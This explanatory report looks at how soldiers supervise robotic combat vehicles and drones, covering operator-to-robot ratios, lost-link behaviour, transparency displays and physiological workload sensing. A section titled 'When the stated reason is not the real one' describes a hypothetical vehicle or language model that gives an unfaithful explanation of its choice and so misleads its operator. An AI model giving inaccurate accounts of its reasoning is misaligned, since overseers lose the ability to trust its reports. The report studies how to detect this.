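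Afterwards the Army concluded that the robots needed a dependable control link, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement before they could add much to a unit. It also found that a crew of two could shoot, move and communicate, but that technology would have to reduce the mental burden of long operations. *Soldiers Stress Test the Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022), an Army account reprinted by MilitarySpot, reports these lessons and describes the follow-up trial in Texas, which had six control vehicles and 12 robots. That was three times as many of each as before, still with two robots per control vehicle.

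By 2024 the Army expected each control vehicle to carry five soldiers: a driver and two pairs, with each pair operating one robot. That July a cavalry platoon tried to run four robots from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third. The subheading of Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required to maneuver Army's early Robotic Combat Vehicles* gives the ratio as three control vehicles for every two robots, but the general's account in the article is three for four. If all three vehicles carried five soldiers, the number of soldiers per robot rose from 2.5 to 3.75. The article gives no reason for the change. The operators may have been overloaded, or the platoon may have needed another radio position or more protection.

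Fan-out as calculated above can't fall below one, since an operator can still run a single machine whose neglect time is zero. The Army planned to use two operators per machine, a ratio of one half, presumably because driving a robot and working its sensors or gun are both continuous jobs. Early Robotic Combat Vehicles were to have little autonomy, so their neglect time was close to zero, and better screens for the operators could not have changed the ratio much.

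The Army had expected to choose one contractor in early 2025 to develop the vehicle, but it cancelled the programme that year. Its fiscal 2026 budget documents include a broader "Autonomy Formation" effort, which Military Times describes as a way to speed up robotics in armoured and infantry units. The new test companies in the corps therefore now have to work out how many soldiers each machine needs.

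One person can supervise more uncrewed aircraft than ground vehicles. An aircraft has no ditches to avoid, so it can usually go longer without help than a vehicle in a wood. Hodges reports in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that, during a training event in Florida, the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two semi-autonomous XQ-58A Valkyrie aircraft while flying their own fighters.

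The highest figure comes from OFFSET, a swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In its trials, which Adams and colleagues studied, one person supervised about 100 robots. If those robots had been independent and each interaction had taken 30 seconds, every robot would have had to run alone for 99 × 30 seconds, or almost 50 minutes, between interactions. Giving orders to groups is much easier. If one order sends 25 robots to search a block of buildings, a supervisor of 100 robots has only four groups to track, and the estimate of four machines applies to those groups. However, she knows little about any single robot. That is more tolerable for a cheap scout than for an armoured vehicle with a gun, so 100 robots per soldier and two soldiers per robot can both be reasonable.

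### The 2026 simulation study

On 30 September 2026 the Army Research Laboratory released a study of a formation much like the example crew's. According to Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation operating one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and small launched drones against a human-controlled enemy. The soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways of coordinating. Their reported workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex, which the laboratory took as a sign that soldiers could use such systems without an unsustainable mental burden.

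This is decent evidence against the fear that soldiers would feel overwhelmed as soon as the mission got complicated. A human enemy also makes the test harder than a scripted enemy would. But the test doesn't show how many machines one soldier can supervise, because 13 people shared the work.

Self-reported workload is also a poor guide to what operators miss. An operator who hasn't noticed that a drone has finished its task, and has left it circling an empty field for five minutes, doesn't feel any busier and may feel less busy. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that adding touch signals to the display improved awareness among people monitoring autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for hazards, while their workload stayed the same. Awareness could just as easily decline without a change in workload scores.

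Workload reports are easier to interpret alongside performance. The same reported workload can come from a crew that has become better at finding the enemy or from one that finds less, probably because it has stopped checking. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* measured both workload and performance in 28 military personnel, who completed ten simulated combat missions, some with software that prompted them to switch tasks and let them reassign work. Missions with the software scored higher on cognitive efficiency, the study's measure of the balance between workload and performance.

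A team's average workload can also hide one overloaded member. In a driving study by Stevenson, of the University of Alabama, automation significantly reduced the driver's workload but didn't change the lookout's, which was higher to begin with. In the example crew, better self-driving would help the two soldiers steering the robots but might not help the commander, who has to make sense of everything they report.

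The result is also hard to interpret because the soldiers got better at the job over the two weeks while the job got harder, and the two effects could have cancelled out. If so, a new crew might find the later missions much more demanding than these soldiers did. A simulation also includes little of the physical exhaustion that reduces attention in the field.

### What a machine can do when the link drops

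All the estimates so far assume that the operator can reach the machine whenever she turns to it. Olsen and Goodrich observed that a communication delay affects a robot much as an operator's neglect does. A broken link has the same effect, but the operator can't end it. If a vehicle works acceptably alone for 90 seconds and the enemy jams its link for five minutes, it will spend three and a half minutes below standard, however attentive its operator is.

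Terrain breaks links too. The radios at Fort Carson needed a line of sight and had a range of a little over a kilometre on flat ground and much less in dense forest, according to AFCEA. Coffman hoped tethered relay drones would extend this to between 1,500 and 2,000 metres. The next year, Army engineers tested protected radio links for driving the robots remotely, according to MilitaryLeak's *US Army Engineers Field Test Robotic Combat Vehicles RCVs Communications* (2021). Better radios make outages rarer, but a machine still needs instructions for what to do when one happens.

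Suppose the left-hand vehicle is driving to the low rise when its signal stops. Its software first has to determine whether the link is lost. With a wait of only one second, the vehicle will react to every brief interruption. But if the software waits 30 seconds and the crew was steering by remote control at 20 kilometres an hour, the vehicle will travel about 170 metres with nobody driving. Once the software concludes that the link is lost, it has four main options.

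The simplest response to a lost link is to stop, and it is the only safe one for a vehicle that can't steer itself. A stationary vehicle won't run anybody over or drive into another unit's line of fire. But it is an easy target, it may block the only track, and the enemy may capture it. An enemy with a jammer can also choose where the vehicle stops.

When the link fails, the vehicle can follow its recorded route back until the signal reappears. It crossed that ground a few minutes earlier, so it probably can again, unless someone has since shelled or mined the route. If the enemy is interfering with satellite navigation, the vehicle needs another way to recognise its route. It may also lead an enemy drone back to the control vehicle. And if it turns round at every outage, the enemy can keep it away from the rise all day just by jamming the link.

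A vehicle that loses its link can continue to carry out its last order. In 2020 Army robots could already drive themselves to a point on the map, and in Europe one had delivered supplies to a command post three kilometres away without help. An Army official admitted at the time that its sensors couldn't tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep. Sensors and software have improved since, but better driving doesn't help if the order is out of date. If a friendly squad occupies the rise during the outage, the crew can't call the vehicle off. That danger is greatest with an armed vehicle, so the rules on the use of force limit what it may engage while out of contact.

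A machine can act on its commander's prior intent. The commander states the purpose and limits beforehand, and the machine chooses how to achieve the purpose when the plan fails. Armies call this mission command when the subordinate is a person. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies it to a robot in an imagined battle. A munition has left a soldier unconscious, and anti-aircraft threats rule out air evacuation. The commander has the medic load the soldier into an uncrewed ground vehicle and gives the vehicle its priorities, control measures and desired end-state, which is to deliver the soldier to surgical care.

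If the vehicle loses its link and finds the road cratered, stopping would leave the casualty without a surgeon, returning would take him back into the battle, and continuing along the planned route would take him into the crater. A vehicle that could act on the commander's intent would look for another road, because the order was to reach a surgeon. It would then have to choose between a fast, rough track and a slow, smooth one, with an injured man aboard and perhaps an enemy watching one of the tracks. The commander may not have said anything about that choice, and the vehicle needs enough computing power on board to make it. Giving the vehicle more routes to choose from also makes it harder for the crew to find, because they have to search a larger area.

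Designers can combine the options. A scouting vehicle might continue for two minutes after losing its signal, then return to the last place where it had one, and then stop under cover. A crew that knew the rule could work out roughly where the vehicle was at any time. Two minutes is about right for a scout but far too short for an ambulance, so the rule should change with the task.

When a jammer stops, all the vehicles it affected may reconnect at once, and each has done something its operator didn't see. The operator has to find out what each vehicle did before she can give it a sensible order. The queue that Cummings and Mitchell described is therefore likely to be longest just after the radios start working again, and a crew that could manage its vehicles in normal conditions may be unable to manage them when they all reconnect.

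### Remote control in Ukraine

In Ukraine, armies have so far mostly kept a person at the controls and tried to keep the link working. Rowland and Hester noted that most Ukrainian ground robots are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, though that evidence doesn't give a more precise share. Jamming often cuts radio links completely, which is a main reason both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag, and the drone still needs a pilot.

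Supply runs and casualty evacuation suit having one operator per vehicle, because the vehicle usually has one place to reach and the operator needs to attend only to that machine until it arrives. Ukraine's experience is strong evidence that robots can take over dangerous work. But because each vehicle still takes up an operator, it is weak evidence that one soldier can supervise several of them under fire.

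Rowland and Hester don't think a brigade can use large numbers of uncrewed vehicles if each one needs a soldier controlling it continuously, Military Times reports, so they want brigades to move beyond that. They describe a progression from operating one system to supervising several, then to coordinating mixed teams, and finally to commanding autonomous formations through mission command. Most of Ukraine's ground robots are at the first step. The US Army's minefield-breaching prototypes are supposed to start further along, operating autonomously under enemy fire and beyond the operator's line of sight. The Army plans to assess them in early 2027.

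## Helping soldiers predict what the machine will do

Soldiers can let a vehicle operate out of sight only if they can roughly predict what it will do there. Otherwise someone has to keep checking on it. The operator in the fan-out example could supervise four vehicles because she could leave each one alone for 90 seconds. If she can't predict a vehicle's next move, she may check on it after 30 seconds and spend another 30 working out what it is doing. She can then supervise only two vehicles, so the Army needs twice as many operators even though the vehicles drive just as well.

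The usual way to help soldiers anticipate a machine's actions is to make it more transparent, meaning that it shows its operator more about what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

### Three levels of transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sorted this information into three levels, adapted from a theory of situation awareness by Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. In her theory, people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and project what will happen next. Chen and colleagues asked what a machine would have to display for its operator to perceive, understand and predict the machine's own behaviour.

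Suppose the example crew's left-hand vehicle is following an approved route to the low rise when it turns off towards a stream bed. The entries in the right-hand column below are invented.

| Level | What the display covers | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed actions | A dashed line along the stream bed, ending at the same rise |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | A mud symbol on the old route, and a farm track crossed out because it is visible from the wood |
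| 3 | Expected outcome and uncertainty | Arrival in five to nine minutes instead of four, with a probable loss of radio contact on the way |

With level 1 alone, the operator knows where the vehicle is going but can't tell a sensible detour from a fault. Level 2 lets her catch a mistake, such as a detour around mud that she knows engineers covered with matting that morning. With level 3, she can see whether the detour affects anyone else, such as the crew of the right-hand vehicle, who were expecting cover in four minutes. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

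The display also has to be quick to read. For a small robot that accompanies a squad, the laboratory's designers put symbols on a satellite map. A green eye meant a clear line of sight, and a hazard symbol could warn that rough ground might overheat the robot. For a mixed group of vehicles, one proposal drew a vehicle's icon larger if the vehicle could reach the target sooner and more solid if it had the right equipment. The operator could then quickly see why the software had not chosen the nearest drone.

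When a vehicle loses its link, another proposed display marks where and when contact ended, where the vehicle was heading, where its instructions now take it, and where it will go once the link returns. The display could shorten the queue that forms when several vehicles reconnect at once, because the operator would already know roughly where to look for each one.

Uncertainty is harder to show. People misjudge extreme probabilities, and a rise from 95% to 99% looks small even though the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues therefore prefer ranges and graphics, such as a wide margin around a projected path, to bare numbers. They also advise describing military outcomes by the chance of success rather than failure, because people take bigger risks to avoid a loss. That advice is debatable, since the wording then steers the commander's decision. At a minimum, the software should describe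 every option in the same way.

### An experiment with two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues, tested the model with participants who directed a simulated group of different uncrewed vehicles from a computer. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the recommendation wrong.

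An operator who always accepted the recommendation would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time. To do better, she had to notice when the software was wrong without rejecting its good recommendations. Participants chose correctly more often as transparency increased. According to Barnes and colleagues, participants with the two fuller displays accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones. Trust ratings also rose, but workload and response times didn't. Earlier research had found that more transparency increased both workload and response times.

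The drop in both kinds of mistake is the best evidence here. The rise in trust is harder to interpret because the model doesn't predict it. Chen and colleagues had written that a transparent display should lower trust in an unreliable machine, since the aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the machine's reliability. Operators can also give higher trust ratings to software that merely looks more thorough.

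Choosing between two finished plans is also a narrow test, because the operator knows a decision is due and has both options in front of her. But when the left-hand vehicle turns off its route, she may be looking at something else.

### When more information gets in the way

Level 3 in that experiment combined predictions with uncertainty information, so nobody could tell which had helped. A follow-up described by Barnes and colleagues separated the two. Uncertainty information improved performance, mostly by helping operators reject bad recommendations, but it didn't significantly raise their trust. Operators also found the display less usable, as Bhaskara (2017) notes in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science organisation.

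Bhaskara compared five studies and found that showing a machine's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding more information made performance worse in some studies. In the only study that measured situation awareness, it improved when the display included reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also included uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two experiments, likewise found that transparency raised trust only up to a point and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

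In a convoy simulation, operators supervised a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats all around their own vehicle. When something unexpected happened, software suggested a new route. Barnes and colleagues report that short written reasons made the operators less likely to accept a bad suggestion, but superfluous detail hurt their performance. The example crew faces a similar problem, because they cannot watch the wood while reading about the left-hand vehicle.

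A sensible design might show the vehicle's intended path all the time and explain it only when someone asks. The software also has to alert the operator whenever the plan changes, in a way that reaches her even if she isn't looking at the screen, because she has no reason to ask for an explanation if she thinks the vehicle is on its planned route.

### Maps, sound, touch and speech

A map overlay is the natural way to show a route, but it only works for someone who is looking at it. This is a much bigger problem for a soldier on foot than for an operator seated in a vehicle, because the soldier needs both hands for a rifle and a lit screen at night may give away the squad's position. Soldiers can hear sound signals while looking elsewhere, but gunfire and radio traffic can make them hard to hear. Touch signals are silent and work in the dark, but they can carry only simple messages.

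Touch signals have worked well in field trials. Barnes and colleagues report that soldiers on a reconnaissance mission at Fort Benning, Georgia, responded faster and more accurately to touch signals from vests than to traditional signals. The vests also helped soldiers navigate at night. Soldiers gave high ratings to gloves that turn hand gestures into commands, but they controlled robots more accurately with a tablet. The gesture systems were also bulky and depended on wireless signals that raised security concerns.

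Annotated pictures are useful when a soldier and a machine need to refer to the same building. In an Israeli simulation, nine participants with combat experience directed a drone by exchanging marked-up images with it, while a person played the part of the drone's software. The participants found a combination of temporary snapshots and permanent landmarks workable.

These channels work best together. When the left-hand vehicle leaves its route, a buzz on the operator's left side could alert her, the map could show the new path, and a spoken sentence could give the reason if she asks.

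### What soldiers ask robots to report

People in a team tell each other things when they judge that the others need to know. Robots have mostly sent continuous video instead, so soldiers have to find what matters in it. Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018), in *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, studied what soldiers would ask for if they had the choice. Twenty-nine soldiers from the Army's officer candidate school moved through a simulated city and identified threats while an unseen robot took a different route. The soldiers could request a text or image report from the robot at any time.

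On average they asked every 12.4 seconds, while the robot had something new to report every ten. They asked less often when they were busiest, making about nine requests per route when people appeared at the highest rate and about 13 at the moderate rate. Barber and colleagues concluded that a robot should take account of how busy the soldier is rather than report at fixed intervals.

A report every 12 seconds is probably more than designers need to plan for. Soldiers in the study had to classify the robot's route as unsafe after three unsafe reports in a row, so anyone who skipped a report risked missing the sequence. But even if soldiers in the field wanted reports half as often, an operator with four robots would get one about every six seconds.

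Seventeen of the soldiers mostly chose text and 12 mostly chose images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Text gave them the number of threats, whereas with an image they had to count the marked figures. Since 25 of the 29 used both formats at some point, a robot should probably offer both.

In another part of the study, the robot asked the soldiers for help. When it needed a route, they chose correctly 72% of the time if long arrows showed each option's obstacles and destination, but only 55% of the time if short arrows showed just the initial direction. The long arrows took more mental effort, rated at 21 out of 100 compared with 13 for the short arrows. When the robot needed to know which building to watch, the soldiers answered correctly 57% of the time with plain boxes around the candidates and 45% of the time when the display also greyed out the surroundings. Yet they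 rated the greyed-out version as more usable. An army that chooses displays based on soldiers' preferences could therefore choose one that leads to more mistakes.

The simulation paused whenever the robot asked for help, so the results show which display led to better answers but not how many threats a soldier would have missed while answering.

### Orders in ordinary language

Operators can also predict a machine better if they know how it has understood their orders. Early voice control made orders easier to interpret by limiting what soldiers could say. In tests that Barnes and colleagues cite from 2014, commercial software recognised 70–80% of commands to small robots when its vocabulary was limited to the task. With a much larger vocabulary, it recognised only 5%, probably because more words sounded alike. The laboratory also worked with British researchers on Controlled English, a restricted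 form of English that software can convert into logical statements.

Those recognition rates are now out of date, and a language model can turn an ordinary sentence into a plan for several robots. Soldiers no longer have to learn a special vocabulary, but misunderstandings are harder to notice. Older software often did nothing when it failed to recognise a word, whereas a language model will produce a plausible plan for almost any sentence. For example, a soldier might order a robot to carry the gear up the hill and wait an hour. The hour could reasonably start immediately or when the robot reaches the top, and the soldier may not learn which reading the robot followed until it leaves too early.

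Orders to a team are more ambiguous. If the example crew's commander says "cover the crossing", the software has to decide whether she means one vehicle or both, and whether the drone should stop searching the wood. To guard against mistakes, the software can draw each vehicle's planned path on the map before anything moves, much as soldiers read orders back over the radio. Reading back every order would slow the crew down, so it makes most sense for orders that are hard to reverse.

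Designers could also limit the language model to choosing from prepared plays and filling in the places and times. The crew already knows what each play looks like, so it can predict what the robots will do from the play's name. But the robots can't carry out an order that fits none of the plays.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Level 2 of the model assumes that the reasons on the display are the ones that produced the choice. A conventional route planner can meet that condition fairly easily. If it adds up penalties for mud, exposure and distance, the display can show the same penalties. But a learned policy, which is a program that training has shaped to turn sensor readings into actions, may contain no list of reasons to show. Designers have to add something that estimates which readings mattered, and the estimate can be wrong.

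A language model can explain its choice in fluent English, but the explanation is also generated text and may omit the factors that drove the choice. An explanation is faithful if it identifies those factors.

Suppose the left-hand vehicle reports that it took the stream bed because of mud. In fact, its training led it to avoid any route that passes a line of trees, and it would have left the planned route even on dry ground. The operator believes the explanation and expects the vehicle to keep to the planned route once the mud dries. She sends the right-hand vehicle forward on that assumption, and it arrives without support. Without an explanation, she might have kept checking on the left-hand vehicle.

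Testers can look for this by changing one factor at a time. They run the same mission in simulation without the mud, and if the vehicle still turns off, mud wasn't necessary for its choice. Then they do the same with the trees. Suppose they find 100 missions in which removing the trees changes the route, and the vehicle's original explanation mentions trees in 30 of them. The explanations are faithful about trees in 30% of those missions. The method can miss real causes, because if mud and trees are each enough to make the vehicle turn, removing either one changes nothing. Testers would also have to remove both together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors.

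In a simulation that Barnes and colleagues describe, a robot explained its choices in text messages based on its own decision calculations. People who understood the basis of its decisions relied on it more appropriately, even when the robot wasn't very capable. A persuasive explanation that didn't reflect those calculations might be accepted just as readily without helping people understand the robot.

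For learned systems, putting more weight on levels 1 and 3 is therefore safer, because the crew can check them against events. If the vehicle forecasts an arrival in five to nine minutes and takes 20, the crew can see that the forecast was wrong without knowing the reasons behind it. The crew could use a record of such forecasts to judge how much to trust the next one. The record wouldn't help much in rare situations, where the crew has few past forecasts to compare and most needs to know the vehicle's reasons.

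### Measurements still missing

The transparency experiments mostly recorded whether operators made the right choice, how much they trusted the software and how hard they felt they were working. Researchers could test prediction more directly by pausing the mission, asking the operator to mark where the vehicle will be in a minute, and comparing her mark with its actual position a minute later. Repeating the test after a software update would show how quickly her predictions go out of date.

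Armies also need to know how long operators can safely look away with each kind of display, since that determines how much labour transparency saves. Barnes and colleagues concluded that researchers still had to establish which settings and formats make uncertainty information useful. A trial with a learned system should include some explanations that its testers know to be unfaithful, to see whether a tired crew with other things to watch notices them.

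## Giving the machine information about the soldier

A crew is more likely to miss a bad explanation when it is tired or busy, and most machines have no information about that. The example crew's drone sends warnings the same way whether the gunner is idle or taking aim. If software could estimate that he was overloaded, it could hold back routine reports until he had time. If it could detect that he hadn't looked at a warning, it could repeat the warning. If several of the crew kept looking at the same hedge, it could send the drone to search there. The second of the Army programme's original four aims, *Quantifying soldier understanding for AI*, covers all of this.

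Asking soldiers how they are coping interrupts them. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a review from two Canadian government research bodies, points out that the standard tests of situation awareness disrupt the task, whereas signals from the brain, eyes and heart are continuous.

### From a sensor to a response

The process starts with sensors. Cameras can follow a soldier's gaze and measure the pupils, electrodes can record heartbeats or the brain's electrical activity, and microphones can pick up speech. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) used most of these sensors on people supervising a simulated robot team. It estimated mental workload from heart activity, pupils, blinks and surrounding noise, and visual workload from eye measurements alone. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025)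 focuses on the voice.

The soldier's controls can also act as a sensor. *Human Agent Interaction for Intelligent Squad Weapon* (Tweedell, 2022) classifies rifle movement using categories borrowed from eye-tracking research: soldiers swing their aim between targets, follow a moving target, or hold still on a stationary one. A motion sensor on the rifle could detect this without making the soldier wear or do anything extra.

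Software then condenses the raw signal into features, such as the average heart rate over the last 12 seconds. A model trained on labelled examples uses these features to estimate the soldier's state. The estimate depends heavily on the labels. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026), a study with 11 participants, used labels that recorded how difficult the task was, and acknowledges that this isn't the same as how hard people felt they were working. For example, an experienced operator may find a difficult mission easy.

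Finally, a rule connects the estimate to an action. For example, the software might hold routine messages for 30 seconds whenever the estimated chance of overload exceeds 70%. A much more ambitious rule would have the machine take over some of the work, which is called adaptive autonomy.

### An experiment on overload

*One size does not fit all* (Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge, 2025) describes an experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory that tested everything except the final rule. The three participants were civilians from the research team with no flying experience. At a desktop simulator, they simultaneously monitored systems, answered radio calls, managed resources and tracked a drifting target. Each completed between 7 and 11 hours of five-minute trials while sensors measured their pupils and heartbeats. After every trial, they rated their workload from 1 to 7, and the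 researchers counted 5 or above as high.

The model classified 12-second stretches of data as high or low workload and was right 80.4% of the time. About 71% of the stretches came from low-workload trials, so labeling every stretch low would have been right about 71% of the time. The model clearly learned something, but the detailed results imply that it identified only 44% of the high-workload stretches and mislabeled 5% of the low-workload ones as high.

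Even that may be optimistic, because Vogl and colleagues don't say whether stretches of data from a single trial could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier. Nobody gave a rating of 7, the only one labelled "overloaded", so the model learned to recognise very busy people rather than overwhelmed ones.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a future detector does better, catching 80% of the cases in which the operator it monitors is overloaded and raising false alarms in 10% of the others. Suppose also that the operator is overloaded 10% of the time (all these numbers are invented). In 1,000 checks, the operator is overloaded in 100, and the detector catches 80 of them. It also raises 90 false alarms in the other 900, so only 80 of its 170 alarms, or 47%, are right.

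Overload is rare, so even a detector with a low rate of false alarms, like this one, produces a lot of them. If a laboratory tested the same detector on people who were overloaded half the time, 89% of its alarms would be right. The detector that Vogl and colleagues built has a lower rate of false alarms but misses more cases of high workload. If high workload occurred 10% of the time, about half of its alarms would be right.

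If the system took over a robotic vehicle at each alarm, it would take control from a capable operator more often than from an overloaded one. If it checked every 12 seconds, it would raise about 51 alarms an hour, 27 of them false. The alarms would probably come in clusters, but the operator would still spend much of the mission working out whether she or the system was driving. She would also get no help a fifth of the times she needed it.

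Designers could make the system wait for two alarms in a row. The errors aren't independent, however, because a loose electrode that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next one too. If they were independent, 88% of the system's double alarms would be right, but it would miss 36% of the overload instead of 20%.

A better approach is to choose actions that do little harm when the alarm is false. A detector that is right 47% of the time may be good enough for delaying a routine fuel report by 30 seconds, which does almost no harm, but it is far too unreliable for changing who controls a vehicle.

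### Cues for changes the operator missed

Repeating a warning is another minor action the machine can take. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested this with 25 cadets and student veterans in a simulated command post. The participants protected a convoy while overseeing three drones, and an eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If a participant hadn't looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box. Each participant did one trial with these cues and one without.

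Scores, which mostly reflected the convoy's condition and the time taken, were higher on average with the cues, but only people who did the trial without cues first improved. The cues could still have helped both groups. If practice and cues help about equally, both would raise scores in the second trial for that group, but they would cancel out in the other group. The cues may instead help only people who already know the task, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

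The cues were at least not annoying, since 88% of participants said they hadn't noticed them. The software also only had to track where the eyes were pointing, not judge anyone's mental state. But the gunner can look straight at a warning without taking it in, and then the system won't repeat it.

### Finding targets from brain signals

Gaze is also a poor guide to what a soldier has found. As *Toward FRP-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* explains, a long look may mean that someone can't identify an object, while a quick glance may be enough to recognise it. Brain signals can help to tell these cases apart. About 300 milliseconds after a person sees something relevant to the task, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a rise in voltage called the P300.

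In *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Human Interest Detection in Complex and Dynamic Settings*, Solon, Gordon and colleagues (2018) used this signal at the Army Research Laboratory. Sixteen men watched a 15-minute video of a drive through a virtual town, looking for people who might be armed and tables that might hide a bomb. A figure or table appeared about every three seconds and stayed for one second. The software had been trained on data from five other experiments and had no earlier data on this task. It scored each man's brain activity whenever his eyes settled on something, then averaged the scores across the group.

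With all 16 men pooled, the software reached an AUC of 0.87 in clear conditions and 0.77 in fog. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the software scores a moment with a target on screen higher than one without, and guessing gives 0.5. The fog result is probably more relevant because the men had to search for targets instead of reacting when something popped up. Accuracy kept rising until the group had 14 members, so the example crew of seven would do worse with the same software. The crew would also rarely all be looking at the same scene. Solon and colleagues analyzed the data afterwards rather than live, and newer software might do better.

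The men also pressed a button for each target, but the electrodes are still useful because pressing a button takes attention away from other work. In Biometric Update's *US Army using VR helmet to link biometrics with automated systems*, the laboratory's Russell Cohen Hoffing describes a drone that could infer at once where a soldier's interest lies, without the soldier doing anything.

A soldier's interest in something doesn't necessarily mean it is dangerous, though. Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017), in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, found that when they kept only the brain readings their software classified with the most confidence, errors on targets and plain backgrounds fell almost to zero. Errors on a third group of images, which were neither targets nor background, stayed high at every level of confidence. In the field, a farmer in a doorway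 might fall into that group. This is also why a passive signal is a weaker instruction than a soldier's deliberate correction.

### The Privileged Sensing Framework

Soldiers and software make mistakes at different times, so a system that tracked which was more reliable at the moment could combine their answers. *The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018), which grew out of research led by Amar Marathe's laboratory, proposes to do this by "privileging" some information, or giving it more weight. The weight depends on the information's source, the task and the goal, and it changes during the mission.

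Marathe complained in R&D World's *New Study Challenges Long-Accepted Views on Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2017) that engineers often treat people as a failsafe, even though skilled people make mistakes when they are tired or their attention shifts. Under the framework, a person is "a special class of sensor" and doesn't automatically have the final say.

An invented example illustrates the principle, though it doesn't use the framework's formula. A gunner thinks the shape under the netting is an armoured vehicle, and the drone's software classifies it as a trailer. Suppose the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the gunner's errors are independent of the software's. The software is right 75% of the time, so its answer counts 3 to 1 for a trailer. When the gunner is rested, he is right 90% of the time, so his answer counts 9 to 1 for a vehicle, and the combined odds are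 3 to 1 for a vehicle. After 14 hours, he is right only 60% of the time, so his answer counts only 1.5 to 1, and the combined odds become 2 to 1 for a trailer.

In *Fuzzy Decision-Making Fuser (FDMF) for Integrating Human-Machine Autonomous (HMA) Systems*, Liu, Pal, Marathe and colleagues (2017) built a system of this kind. It combines brain signals, button presses and computer vision to find targets in a rapid stream of images. Each source gives every image a score between 0 and 1. If a score is close to that source's threshold between target and non-target, the system assigns much of that source's weight to "could be either", which gives the other sources more influence on the answer.

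That handles a source that is unsure, but a tired gunner can also be wrong without hesitating. To discount his answer, the system would need a separate estimate of how tired he is, and that estimate would have all the errors described above. If it wrongly rates an alert soldier as tired, the system will give his answer less weight even when he is right.

Treating people as sensors is also in tension with human authority. Marathe said the framework preserves the human as a "primary, critical and central authority", which is possible only if the system combines evidence and leaves the decision to someone. In the example, the commander should still decide what to do about the shape. She should also see that the gunner and the software disagreed, because a display that showed only "trailer" would hide his objection. The published support for the framework comes mainly from proof-of-concept simulations,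 and in 2017 Marathe estimated that a general version was about 20 years away.

### Sensors on moving soldiers

Body sensors work worst when soldiers are most active. *Tactical-Grade Wearables and Authentication Biometrics* reports that movement and shifting electrodes disturb heart recordings, and that the optical sensors in wristbands are extremely sensitive to movement. Sweat can also loosen electrodes. Even a clean recording may mislead, since carrying ammunition raises a soldier's pulse regardless of mental workload.

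Engineers use software to filter out noise and motion sensors to help account for exertion. Lane and Rexwinkle want teams to rely on data that systems can collect unobtrusively during the mission, which favours rifle movements and button presses over scalp electrodes. Vehicle crews will probably be easier to monitor than soldiers on foot, because they sit facing a screen.

Differences between people also make workload harder to predict. Vogl and colleagues' model predicted the exact workload rating correctly 51% of the time when trained on everyone's data combined, and 61–65% of the time when trained separately for each person. The combined model was tested on the same three people it had learned from, so it would probably do worse with a new soldier. The researchers suggest building personal models where the benefit justifies the effort. At seven hours of recording each, a company of 100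 soldiers would need 700 hours. They also suggest that military pilots may resemble each other more than civilians do, in which case one model might work for all of them, but they haven't tested this.

There is still little evidence from the field. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* finds that signal quality still limits real-time monitoring in field conditions, and *Real-time monitoring of military health and readiness* finds few or no models of mental performance in military settings. In *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload*, Dias, Michael and colleagues (2026) studied simulated military critical care during transport, which is more realistic than a set of desktop tests. *Continuous Monitoring of Recruits During Military Basic Training to Mitigate Attrition* followed soldiers outside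 the laboratory, in Belgium, but to identify recruits who might leave the army rather than to change how a machine behaves. More than 40% of recruits there leave early.

### Enemy interference and consent

An enemy who knows that drones fly wherever soldiers look can use a conspicuous decoy to draw the drones away. Pooling several soldiers' signals, as Solon and colleagues did, reduces the effect of one person's lapse but doesn't help when a decoy draws everyone's attention. It would be safer to add the place where soldiers are looking to the drone's search list without sending the drone there immediately. Sensors that transmit by radio create another risk, because the enemy may use the signal to locate the crew or learn that it is exhausted. Processing the data on the soldier's body or sending it over a cable would reduce that risk.

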